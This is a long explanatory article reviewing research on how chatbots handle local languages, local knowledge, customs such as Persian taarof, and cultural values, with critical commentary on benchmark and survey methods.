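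The sentences are less of a problem because the recordings are spread much more evenly across them than across speakers. The most frequently recorded 36% of sentences account for half of the checked recordings. But volunteers read these sentences aloud, and people speak differently when they phone a clinic or argue with a bank. Jahani and colleagues did not train a speech recognizer on the recordings, so they don't report a word error rate. Their results suggest that the project now needs new speakers, especially older ones, more than extra hours from its busiest volunteers.

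## Chatbots' knowledge of local languages, facts and customs

A perfect transcript of a Pashto question is of little use if the chatbot has no information about life in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Users quickly notice when a chatbot writes their language badly, but gaps in its local knowledge are harder to spot, so researchers test for them with local exams, residents' answers, fill-in sentences and role-play.

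### Exam questions from the country itself

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from school, university, professional and driving exams in 86 countries. The questions are in 91 languages, 32 of them African. About 78% had never appeared in a published test set, so developers are less likely to have trained models on them.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to sort the questions by how the answer depends on place. The answer to an algebra problem is the same everywhere, while a speed limit varies by country. Some local facts, such as major historical events, are in English reference works, but others, such as the name of a traditional instrument, appear mostly in local sources. People who sorted a sample of the questions agreed with the model's categories 76% of the time.

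These are the shares of correct answers when the questions were in their original language. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Same answer everywhere | Varies by country | Widely documented local fact | Fact mostly in local sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 77.7% | 86.4% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.2% | 86.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 83.3% | 67.0% |
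| Gemma 4 31B (free to download) | 70.9% | 66.5% | 80.0% | 57.0% |

Every model did worst on facts found mostly in local sources. The main results include no human score, and many people would fail a medical licensing question in their own language, so a typical resident might score above or below 75%.

The first version of the test, *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), covered 44 languages, and GPT-4o answered 77% to 79% of its questions correctly. The new test covers twice as many languages, so the similar scores in 2026 don't mean that models have stopped improving.

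A model can get an exam question wrong because it misreads the language or because it doesn't know the fact. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) sorted the errors that four models made on the first version in eight languages. Between 81% and 98% of the errors were factual, and few were misreadings.

For the new version, Romanou and colleagues also asked every question in English translation. If 23 models together did no better than guessing in either language, they counted the fact as missing from current models. This was true of 13.6% of the questions about local facts, and of more than 30% in a few countries. Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares among countries with many questions. A wrong answer key would produce the same pattern, so some of these facts may not be missing.

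### Everyday questions answered by residents

Exams leave out most of what people learn from daily life, such as what schoolchildren snack on or when families have dinner. The BLEnD test covers these things. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, extended it to 33 combinations of language and place for a research competition. For each new combination, they recruited at least five people who had spent at least half their lives there and asked them to answer without search engines or AI.

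In the short-answer version, the model writes its own answer, which counts only if it matches one the residents gave. In the multiple-choice version, the question is in English, and each of the four options comes from a different country or region. The organizers tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on both:

| Place (local language) | Short answer, local language | Short answer, English | Multiple choice |
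|---|---|---|---|
| France (French) | 78.6% | 67.4% | 97.4% |
| Japan (Japanese) | 66.4% | 54.0% | 89.0% |
| Egypt (Arabic) | 64.6% | 58.2% | 94.3% |
| Bulgaria (Bulgarian) | 60.2% | 57.0% | 99.2% |
| Basque Country (Basque) | 46.0% | 53.6% | 93.2% |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0% | 60.0% | 91.1% |
| Morocco (Arabic) | 31.2% | 43.4% | 84.9% |

The high multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. On a question about Morocco, for example, it can pick the right answer by recognizing which option sounds Moroccan, but people asking a chatbot for help don't give it four options. The best competition entry, which combined the newer GPT-5.2 with a search through documents about each region, averaged 59.5% on short answers, the same as GPT-4.1 on its own.

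The short-answer scores are probably too low, because the scoring software rejects many good answers that use different wording. When people regraded one team's Persian answers, the score rose by 18 percentage points. Residents also disagree with one another, so a sixth resident would not score 100% either. Bhandari reports that people scored 92% on another test, CulturalBench, while models scored below 62% on its hard version. This is only a rough comparison, and the results date from 2025.

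The original *BLEnD* (2024) covered 16 countries and regions, and its lowest reported score, 12.18%, is probably the source of the 12% for Ethiopian culture cited earlier. In 2026, some teams had near-perfect scores on the Ethiopian questions. Models have improved, but the questions had been public for two years, and Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that developers trained newer models on them. The table therefore uses only the new questions.

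### Arab and Western words in the same sentence

A fill-in test measures which words a model predicts for a blank, without asking it a question. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023) introduced one for Arabic and found that models favored Western names and foods even where only Arab ones made sense. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, built a larger version, CAMeL-2, with 58,086 names, foods, places and other items in both Arabic and English. Their "Western" items come from all of Europe and North America.

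One sentence describes an Arab lunch and leaves a gap for the dish. The researchers put in an Arab dish and then a Western one, and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to them:

bias score = comparisons in which the Western word is more probable / all comparisons

The researchers chose sentences that only Arab items fit, so a model that fully adapted to the context would score close to 0%, and no human baseline is needed. In English, scores for names and places fell to between 15% and 30%. They were higher in Arabic, and scores for food and drink were poor in both languages.

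Surprisingly, models did better on Arab culture in English than in Arabic. A second test, in which models had to find the name or dish in a longer text, helps explain why. In Arabic, Meta's Llama 3.3 found 95.6% of Western place names but only 80.7% of Arab ones. In English, it found 99.9% of the Western names and 98.6% of the Arab ones.

Many Arab names are also ordinary Arabic words. "Makloube", the name of a dish, also means "flipped". In Arabic, models were less accurate on words that appeared more than a million times in a large web collection, often because most of those uses had another meaning. They did best with words that appeared between 1,000 and 100,000 times. Rare words were also a problem, but the errors on very common words suggest that adding more Arabic text would not fix every error.

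Naous and Xu tested models from 2024 and earlier. The fill-in test is difficult to repeat on the newest chatbots because several companies don't provide the word probabilities it requires.

### When a polite answer is wrong

An Iranian taxi driver may tell a passenger that the ride is free. This is taarof, a Persian custom of ritual politeness, and the passenger is expected to insist on paying. Thanking the driver and leaving would be rude in Iran, even though it is polite by American standards.

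*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces 450 such scenes, which five native speakers reviewed. About 70% call for taarof. In the rest, it would be out of place. For example, when an employee offers the boss a special tea, a refusal would seem disrespectful. The model being tested plays one of the people in the scene, and GPT-4 judges whether its reply fits the custom. In a check of 50 replies, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 94% of the time.

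| Who replied | Scenes that call for taarof | Other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| People who grew up with Persian as a family language | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five AI models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Each human group had only 11 people, but the gap between native speakers and models is too large to be explained by who happened to take part. A standard politeness detector would not have revealed the problem, since it rated 84.5% of one model's replies as polite when only 41.7% fitted the custom.

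The scenes were in English and mentioned Iran. When the researchers translated them into Persian, GPT-4o scored 33.1 points higher on taarof scenes, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. The models had evidently learned much about taarof but often failed to apply it in English. An Iranian who writes to a British colleague through an English-language assistant could therefore get worse advice than one who asks in Persian. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so current chatbots may do much better.

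### How translated tests mislead

Writing new questions for every country is expensive, so many developers instead translate an English test, usually MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions with a strong American slant. Global MMLU contains the same questions in 42 languages. It found that 28% of MMLU questions depend on cultural knowledge, and that models' rankings on those questions differ considerably from their rankings on the rest, according to Bhandari.

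A question about which amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, translated into Yoruba, tests whether a model can read Yoruba and knows American law. A model could answer it correctly without knowing any Nigerian law, which a legal-aid service in Ibadan needs it to know.

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page reports Global MMLU results for its Claude models, as a percentage of each model's own English score:

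| Model | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

These percentages can also make a gap look smaller than it is. Haiku 5.5's Yoruba score was 87.0% of its English score. If it got 90% of the questions right in English, it would have got 78.3% right in Yoruba, and its error rate would have more than doubled, from 10% to 21.7%.

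Translated tests are useful for measuring language ability because the questions are the same in every language, but they are a poor guide to whether a product suits a country. On its page, Anthropic advises developers that communicating well often requires cultural and regional awareness as well as translation.

### Three misunderstandings

In 2023, when given a story about a couple who left a 4% tip at a restaurant in Madrid, ChatGPT suggested that they were frugal, short of money or unhappy with the service, according to The Conversation. That would be a reasonable guess in North America, where 15% to 25% is normal. In Spain people don't have to tip, so a 4% tip isn't a sign of a complaint.

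By early 2024, ChatGPT correctly mentioned cultural differences when someone asked whether a tip was appropriate. It's unclear whether this came from more training data or from a specific fix by OpenAI. The new question was also easier because it asked directly about tipping customs, while the original story required the model to bring them up unprompted.

ChatGPT made a similar mistake with a story about guests who arrived for dinner at 8:30 p.m. It offered reasons why they were late, although the story didn't include the time of the invitation. It had apparently assumed a North American dinner at about 6 p.m., but for a user in Madrid, 8:30 could be on time. A better reply for users in any country would have pointed out that the invitation time was missing.

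The Indonesian word "malu" has no exact English equivalent. Dictionaries often translate it as "shame" or "embarrassment", but anthropologists describe something closer to a shared awareness of one's place among other people. Someone may feel malu after speaking out of turn in front of elders, or because a relative's behavior reflects badly on the household.

Barkin (2026), in *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the word. When he asked for a definition, they mentioned its social side. When he described a situation that used the word, all three treated malu as a private emotion, and one typical reply recommended self-reflection and building confidence. A person who feels malu about a brother's behavior may need advice on how to approach the elders or restore the family's standing, and more confidence would not help with either. (The individualism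 of such advice is a question of values, which the next section covers.)

A few examples can't show how often chatbots make these mistakes, but the malu case shows why testers should include realistic situations as well as direct questions. A model might correctly answer the BLEnD question about when Spaniards eat dinner and still describe the 8:30 guests as late.

### Do models think in English?

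Barkin cites a University of Oxford study as evidence that chatbots reason in English and then translate the result. Research on models' internal workings makes this less certain.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, h. The model turns the last list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

probabilities = softmax(W × h)

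W is a table with one row per token, and softmax scales the results so that they add up to 1. Researchers can apply the same formula to an earlier layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. When a model translates the French word "fleur" into Chinese, for example, a middle layer might give the English word "flower".

Wendler and colleagues reported this kind of English detour in 2024 in Llama 2, a Meta model trained mostly on English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut found it again in translations between two non-English languages (*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, 2026). The detour was weaker in Aya-23, which handles more languages, and weaker still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three.

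They also tried a second method on the same layers, comparing the numbers with the typical pattern for each language, and found much less English. Nobody has an independent record of which language a model "uses" internally, so the researchers can't tell which method is more accurate. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which are small compared with the largest models.

Even a clear English signal would reveal little about culture. Finding the word "flower" in a middle layer does not show that the model uses an American view of flowers, and people in India and Nigeria speak English too. Bayazit and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal numbers and partly separated the concept from the language of the output. They leave open whether the English signal predicts mistakes that users would notice. Linking it to the malu replies would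 require weakening the signal and checking whether the advice changed.

The exam results offer a different kind of evidence. If a model simply translated each question into English, answered it and translated back, asking in the local language should give no advantage. But the leading models did better in the local language, especially on facts found mostly in local sources. The table shows how many points higher each model scored in the local language than in English:

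| Model | Same answer everywhere | Fact mostly in local sources | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +11.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +9.1 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +6.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −1.1 | +6.8 | 7.9 |

The first column probably reflects flaws in the English translations, which GPT-5.5 produced and people did not fully check. Subtracting it leaves an advantage of 5 to 8 points. Translation flaws could still explain part of that, since a local dish is harder to translate than an equation. But together with the taarof results, the remaining advantage suggests that the language of a question affects which knowledge a model uses.

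Models don't always default to an American outlook when they write in English. For *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write 600 English metaphors for time, death, success, family and freedom. Some prompts named the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, and others named no culture. They then measured whether the metaphors written without a named culture were closer in meaning to the American ones or to those for each of the other four countries. In six of the 20 comparisons they were closer to the American metaphors, in two they were closer to another country's (Japan's for success and Brazil's for freedom), and in 12 there was no clear difference.

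Naming a culture in the prompt sometimes made the model repeat itself. In 17 of 20 attempts at an Indian metaphor for death, it described a clay pot breaking and the air inside rejoining the sky. The image comes from Hindu philosophy, so the model had learned something real about India, but it rarely used any other image.

### Which gaps remain

The best models now perform almost as well in the widely spoken languages that companies report as they do in English. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches at least 99.2% of its English score in every language on Anthropic's list except Yoruba, where it reaches 98.5%. The gap is still large in some cheaper models, such as Haiku, which reaches 87.0% in Yoruba.

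The gap between English and local languages is also large in many models that anyone can download. Romanou and colleagues examined 20 such models on questions about local facts, and 18 did better in English than in the local language, by up to 11 points. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that size narrows the gap. A developer who chooses a free model for a Hausa or Amharic product therefore can't assume that a bigger version will solve the problem.

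In the BLEnD competition, which tests everyday knowledge, the GPT-5.2 entry did better in Basque than in English, whereas GPT-4.1 had done better in English. GPT-5.2 did worse in some other local languages. On questions about Ireland, it scored 48.8% in Irish and 59.4% in English. It scored 32.0% in Arabic and 47.8% in English for Morocco, and 36.0% in Tamil and 52.2% in English for Sri Lanka. Strict matching may have lowered the Moroccan Arabic score, because the language is mainly spoken and has no single standard spelling. But the low English score for Morocco suggests that the model also lacks local knowledge.

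Results can differ between countries that share a language. On the exam questions, asking in Spanish instead of English helped more than average for Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and less than average for Panama and Uruguay. A company that tests its chatbot only on questions from Spain or Mexico could miss these differences.

The best model overall isn't always the best for a particular language. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first in 55 of the 91 languages. Another model beat it in the other 36, though the difference was statistically significant in only eight of those. Model rankings differed most from the overall ranking in Oromo, Tangale, Maithili, Jju and Ewe. None of the five is on Anthropic's list, so a buyer who needs one of them would have to run their own test.

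## Whose values chatbots express

Questions of values, such as whether a daughter should defy her parents, have no agreed correct answer, unlike factual questions such as when people in Madrid eat dinner. To study chatbots' values, researchers therefore compare their opinions and advice with what people in different countries tell survey interviewers. In the best-known studies, chatbots' responses are closer to those of people in Finland or Australia than in Jordan or Ghana. The evidence is much weaker on exactly how closely each model matches particular countries, and on why.

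### A map of countries' values

Most of the human answers come from the World Values Survey, which has questioned people in more than 100 countries since 1981. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to place countries on a map of cultural values.

The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. People in traditional societies put more weight on religion, authority and family, and are less accepting of divorce and abortion. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression. At the survival end, people care most about economic and physical security. At the self-expression end, they put more emphasis on personal well-being, gender equality and tolerance of foreigners and gay people.

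A list titled *Inglehart’s values* shows which five questions make up the vertical axis. The other five mainly determine the horizontal one.

| Traditional or secular | Survival or self-expression |
|---|---|
| How important God is in your life | How happy you are |
| Whether abortion is justifiable | Whether most people can be trusted |
| How proud you are of your nationality | Whether you have signed a petition |
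| Whether more respect for authority would be good | Whether homosexuality is justifiable |
| Which qualities children should learn, such as obedience or independence | What the country's main goals should be, such as order or free speech |

A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the two weighted combinations of answers that best separate the countries. A country's position on each axis is then a sum over the ten questions:

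position = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀

Here z is how far the country's average answer lies from the average of all countries, and w is the question's weight on that axis. After rescaling the axes to match the published map, researchers can measure how far apart two points are:

distance = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

To place a chatbot, they ask it the same ten questions and treat its answers as if they were a country's averages.

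### Where the first studies placed GPT

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared an OpenAI GPT model's answers to 262 survey items with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations, sampling 1,000 answers from the model for each question. The model's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, New Zealand, Britain and Germany. They were furthest from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

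The researchers also had a measure of how much 49 of these nations differ culturally from the United States. The model's answers were less like those of nations that differ more (a correlation of −0.70). But the resemblance was at least as closely related to a country's level of human development (0.85), so the study can't easily separate the effect of being Western from the effect of being rich.

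In another test, the model chose which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and a beard. WEIRD people tend to pair the hair with the beard because they are in the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair the hair with the shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. The model's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed chatbots on the Inglehart-Welzel map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. The later, published version covers five GPT models and 107 countries and territories. The researchers told each model in English to answer as "an average human being", and for all but the oldest model they averaged the results over ten similar wordings.

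| Model | Nearest country | Distance | Furthest country | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sweden | 0.24 | Jordan | 5.14 |
| GPT-4 | Australia | 0.86 | Jordan | 4.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Netherlands | 0.21 | Jordan | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o | Finland | 0.20 | Jordan | 4.10 |

All five models were on the self-expression side of the Inglehart-Welzel map, near the English-speaking and Protestant Europe groups. They differed more on the vertical axis, which runs from traditional to secular values.

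The United States was not among the three nearest countries for any of the four models in the table. This counts slightly against the idea that American web pages produce American values. People who write online may be more liberal than the average American, or post-training may have shifted the models' values. Tao and colleagues suggest three possible causes (the English prompts, the training text and the values of OpenAI's American staff) but did not test them.

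*The Economist* repeated the exercise in 2026 with 25 newer models. According to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post that quotes the article at length, most of the models were more secular and more self-expressive than the Western countries. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was also high on self-expression but much more traditional. "Western" therefore describes the models' positions on the map only roughly, since many of them lie beyond the Western countries.

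### Asking for advice

Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary conversations. Users rarely ask a chatbot survey questions such as how important God is in its life, but many ask for advice about their parents or marriage.

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) used ten personal dilemmas instead of survey questions. In one, a woman who married six months ago has a career she spent years building. Her husband, supported by both families, expects her to quit and run the household. She doesn't want to, and she asks what she should do.

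The study put the dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for users in ten countries: Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany, Japan and the United States. There were four versions of each prompt:

| Version | Language | Includes a sentence such as "I am from India" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | No |
| 2 | Local language | No |
| 3 | Local language | Yes |
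| 4 | English | Yes |

Version 1 is the same for every country, so it ran only once per model and dilemma. Comparing versions 3 and 4 isolates the effect of language, except for Nigeria, where both are in English.

Two other AI models then scored each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the study used the average. If one judge gave the advice to the young wife a 4 and the other gave it a 5, its score would be 4.5. The last step was to subtract a benchmark based on World Values Survey answers from the user's country:

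gap = advice score − country's benchmark

The models' advice was more individualist than local opinion by an average of 0.76 points. The difference was 1.85 points for Nigeria, 0.82 for India and 0.68 for Germany. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than local opinion, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata concludes that models rely on an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded.

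The gap was largest for the dilemmas about the wife's career and an arranged marriage, at about 1.8 points each. For the dilemma about an employee who thinks the manager is making a serious mistake, the gap was −0.26, meaning the advice was slightly more deferential than the benchmark.

Even if these figures are accurate, they don't fit a simple Western bias well, because the gap is nearly as large for Germany as for India.

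### A problem with the benchmarks

A more serious flaw in the benchmarks is that the study's survey question numbers belong to different questions in the official data catalog. The study uses Q71 to measure attitudes to authority, but that question is about confidence in the government, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024). It uses Q75 for gender roles, but IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) lists Q75 as confidence in universities. It uses Q31 for obedience, but another IHSN entry lists Q31 as whether men make better business executives than women.

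These three questions supply the benchmarks for six of the ten dilemmas. The study's data suggest that it used the wrong questions, though it may only have misprinted the question numbers. On "authority", China has the lowest possible benchmark and Mexico the highest. This fits the very high trust in government that Chinese respondents report, but would be strange for attitudes to authority.

The scales don't match either. Several benchmarks are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which the paper explains by saying that those countries' averages are at the end of the question's answer scale. That could happen only if everyone in the country gave the same extreme answer. More likely, the calculation set the lowest country to 1 and the highest to 5, so a benchmark of 5 means that a country is the most individualist of those compared, not that it is strongly individualist.

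This matters most for Japan, which has a benchmark of 5.00 on four dilemmas. The advice can't score above 5, so the gap on those four can't be positive whatever a model says. Adding the gaps back to the published benchmarks gives a rough idea of the advice itself:

| Country | Average benchmark | Gap | Implied advice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2.22 | +0.82 | 3.04 |
| Japan | 4.11 | −0.43 | 3.68 |
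| Nigeria | 2.05 | +1.85 | 3.90 |
| Germany | 3.51 | +0.68 | 4.19 |

If these figures are right, Japanese users got more individualist advice than Indian users did, and their negative gap comes from an unusually high benchmark. The stereotype explanation may still be true, but this study is weak evidence for it. (The paper also gives two different benchmarks for the wife's dilemma in India, 2.08 and 1.00. The first is India's average over all five survey questions.)

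Some results do not depend on the benchmarks. On a separate scale for personal autonomy, the three models averaged between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5, so their advice strongly favored individual choice. Adding the user's country to an English prompt made the advice more collectivist, although for Claude the difference could be due to chance. Changing the language while still naming the country had a very small effect, in opposite directions for Claude (−0.14) and Gemini (+0.14).

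Even these scores call for some caution, because the two judges agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575) and their instructions included the user's country, which could have influenced their scores. Also, nobody from the ten countries rated the advice.

### How much of a position is noise

A model may give a different answer when researchers repeat a question or reword it slightly. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured this for 12 models on the ten map questions. They ran each question ten times with one wording, then tried 30 wordings: ten each in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. For each model and question they calculated a ratio:

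noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between reruns + variation between wordings) / variation between models

Each variation is a standard deviation. For example, when Gemma 2, a small Google model, rated the importance of God from 1 to 10, its answers varied by 1.62 between reruns and 1.52 between wordings of the question. The average answers of the 12 models varied by 1.90, so its ratio for this question is (1.62 + 1.52) / 1.90, or 1.65.

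The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 model-question pairs for which the researchers could calculate it. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the noise exceeds the cultural signal in these cases.

But the "signal" in this formula is the spread between models, and the formula doesn't use any country's answers. Suppose all 12 models rate homosexuality as highly justifiable, with average answers around 9 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If one model's answers vary by 0.6 across reruns and wordings, its ratio is 2, well into the range that the study treats as invalid. That noise would make it hard to tell which model is the most tolerant, but it wouldn't explain why all of them are about six points above a country whose average is 3. A high ratio therefore means that the question can't be used to tell the models apart, but it is little evidence about whether they share a Western lean.

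The formula is also deliberately strict. If the two standard deviations are independent, adding them overstates their combined effect, and the usual method (the square root of the sum of their squares) would reduce Gemma's ratio to 1.17. The ratio also describes a single answer, while a position on the map averages answers to ten wordings, which cancels out some of the noise. For a few commercial models, the ratios are too low instead. Claude's reruns used settings that allowed no variation, so its true ratios are probably higher.

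Averaging the ten wordings in a set does not remove the effect of tone, because all ten have the same tone. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B, a French model, by 2.41 units, while the smallest shift for any model was 0.11. For comparison, the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in the study by Tao and colleagues was 2.42. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone moved models toward secular and self-expressive values, so a researcher using either tone would find a stronger Western lean than one using neutral wording.

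These are the positions with neutral wording. A higher first number means more self-expression, and a higher second number means more secular values.

| Model | Developer's base | Self-expression | Secular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi 6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
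| Phi-3 Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 |

All ten models are on the self-expression side, which confirms that part of the earlier finding, but they are scattered on the vertical axis, with six on the secular side and four on the traditional side. The 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 differ mainly in size, yet they are 4.8 units apart, further than GPT-4o was from Jordan. A company comparing two models' values should not rely on a single pair of coordinates.

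Llama 3.1 8B and AceGPT were not given a position because they refused some of the questions. Llama gave no rating for homosexuality or abortion with any of the 30 wordings. Safety training may make models refuse the questions that best distinguish cultures.

### Do Chinese and Arabic models land closer to home?

Nguyen and Ahmad argue that Chinese models did not land near China, or Arabic models near the Arab world, as they would have if the origin of their training data determined their values. All four Chinese models landed on the self-expression side, including Qwen, which was trained heavily on Chinese text. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the Western lean partly to the test itself.

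Their Arabic example is much weaker. AceGPT, which had further training on Arabic text, refused to answer a question about how proud it was of its nationality, so the researchers could not place it on the map. To illustrate, they filled in the midpoint of the scale for that answer, which put AceGPT near East Asia and Eastern Europe. They do not endorse this estimate, and without a measured position for AceGPT, the example can't show that Arabic data failed to change the model's values.

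The Chinese result suggests that data origin is not the only cause, but the study asked every question in English. A Chinese model has also learned from English text, which may influence its answers to English questions. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu asked GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 World Values Survey questions in English and in Chinese, and the answers grouped by language more than by model. Qwen might therefore have answered differently in Chinese.

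Even so, using the local language does not reliably produce local values. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a model's moral judgments varied with the language of the question, but the variation did not reproduce the real differences between countries. The match was closest for WEIRD countries. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models' answers with survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. In Google's Gemma family, models with better language skills matched local values more closely, but OpenAI's models and OLMo showed no consistent pattern.

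Other evidence suggests that training data does influence values. *The Economist* also tested Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Its answers rated God as extremely important and described it as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". The article describes research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5 and other models political questions in English and 37 other languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favored the government compared with those in English. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) reports American framing in an early version of GPT-3, before extensive fine-tuning.

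*Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Western models put "Autonomy" first while Chinese models favored "Harmony", and attributed the difference to both pretraining and human feedback. A model's origin can therefore affect its priorities even if the ten map questions don't show it.

Companies in the same country also produce models with different values. PsyPost describes a study in which Google's Gemini favored progressive values and Grok leaned toward conservative nationalism. When *The Economist* asked whether very rich people usually deserve their success, Grok mostly agreed, ChatGPT partly agreed and Claude partly disagreed. The companies behind these three chatbots are all American and presumably train on many of the same web pages, so their post-training choices are a likely reason for the difference.

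### Is a national average the right target?

Both the map and the dilemma study treat a country's average as the standard that a model should match, which can mislead even in a simple case. Suppose half of a country's people rate the justifiability of divorce 2 out of 10 and the other half rate it 8. The average is 5, a rating nobody gave. A model that answers 5 is three points away from everyone. A model that answers 8 agrees with half the people and is six points away from the rest, so it also misses by three points on average. Yet measured against the national average, the first model is perfect and the second is badly biased.

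People within a country also disagree about values. In *The Economist*'s test, most models leaned left on American political questions, at least in English. A conservative in Texas may find the values of an American company's chatbot as foreign as someone in Amman does.

The average is an even worse guide for someone who asks for advice because she disagrees with the people around her. The young wife has already said she wants to keep her job. If most people in her country think she should give it up, that does not make it the right advice for her. A chatbot that supports her wish may score high on individualism only because it took account of what she said. Several of the other dilemmas are similar, including one about a person whose family opposes the therapy a doctor recommended.

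Local opinion still matters because it is part of her situation. She may need to know how her in-laws are likely to react, which relative could mediate, and whether she could support herself if the marriage failed. A chatbot can consider this without adopting the majority's view of what wives should do. Simply advising her to put herself first could be bad advice in both Lagos and Berlin if it ignores what she stands to lose.

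Matching a country's average opinion could also harm minorities. Where most people say that homosexuality is never justifiable, a chatbot that matched this view would tell a gay teenager the same. In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia therefore checked models' answers against human rights principles as well as the values of WEIRD countries. Under the human rights standard, whether an answer is acceptable doesn't depend on how closely it matches local opinion.

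Chatbots can't always follow each user's own values, because users often leave them unstated. Someone who assumes the eldest child looks after the parents may not mention it when asking about a job abroad. The chatbot then has to ask or guess, and the average values of the user's country may be a better guess than Finland's.

National averages are more useful when the output is for a whole population. A health ministry that uses a model to draft a leaflet, or a researcher who uses one to simulate survey answers, needs it to reflect what people in the country think. Averages can also reveal a tendency that no single conversation would. One Nigerian who gets individualist advice may have wanted it, but if a thousand Nigerians with very different views all get it, the model is probably not basing its advice on what they said.

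## Effects on usefulness and adoption

A chatbot whose answers suit people in Finland better than people in Ghana may still be useful in both countries. To find out whether bias makes a product less valuable, researchers have to measure how much people gain from using it or how many people use it.

### A writing assistant in India and the United States

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each person wrote four short texts in English, of at least 50 words each. Three were about their favorite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

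The researchers randomly assigned some participants to write with AI. Whenever those participants paused for a tenth of a second, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested up to ten words in gray, much as Gmail does. They could press Tab to accept the words or keep typing. The model received the topic of the text but not the writer's country. It suggested Western things by default and Indian ones once the writer had typed something Indian. In a trial run, adding the instruction "Give American suggestions" made no visible difference.

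### Who gained more

The paper's abstract says that AI gave Americans greater efficiency gains than Indians. The average time per text doesn't support this:

| Participants | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 278 seconds | 180 seconds | 99 seconds (35%) |
| American | 232 seconds | 161 seconds | 71 seconds (30%) |

Indians saved slightly more time than Americans, but the difference could be due to chance. Given the margin of error, their true saving could be anywhere from 85 seconds more to 30 seconds less.

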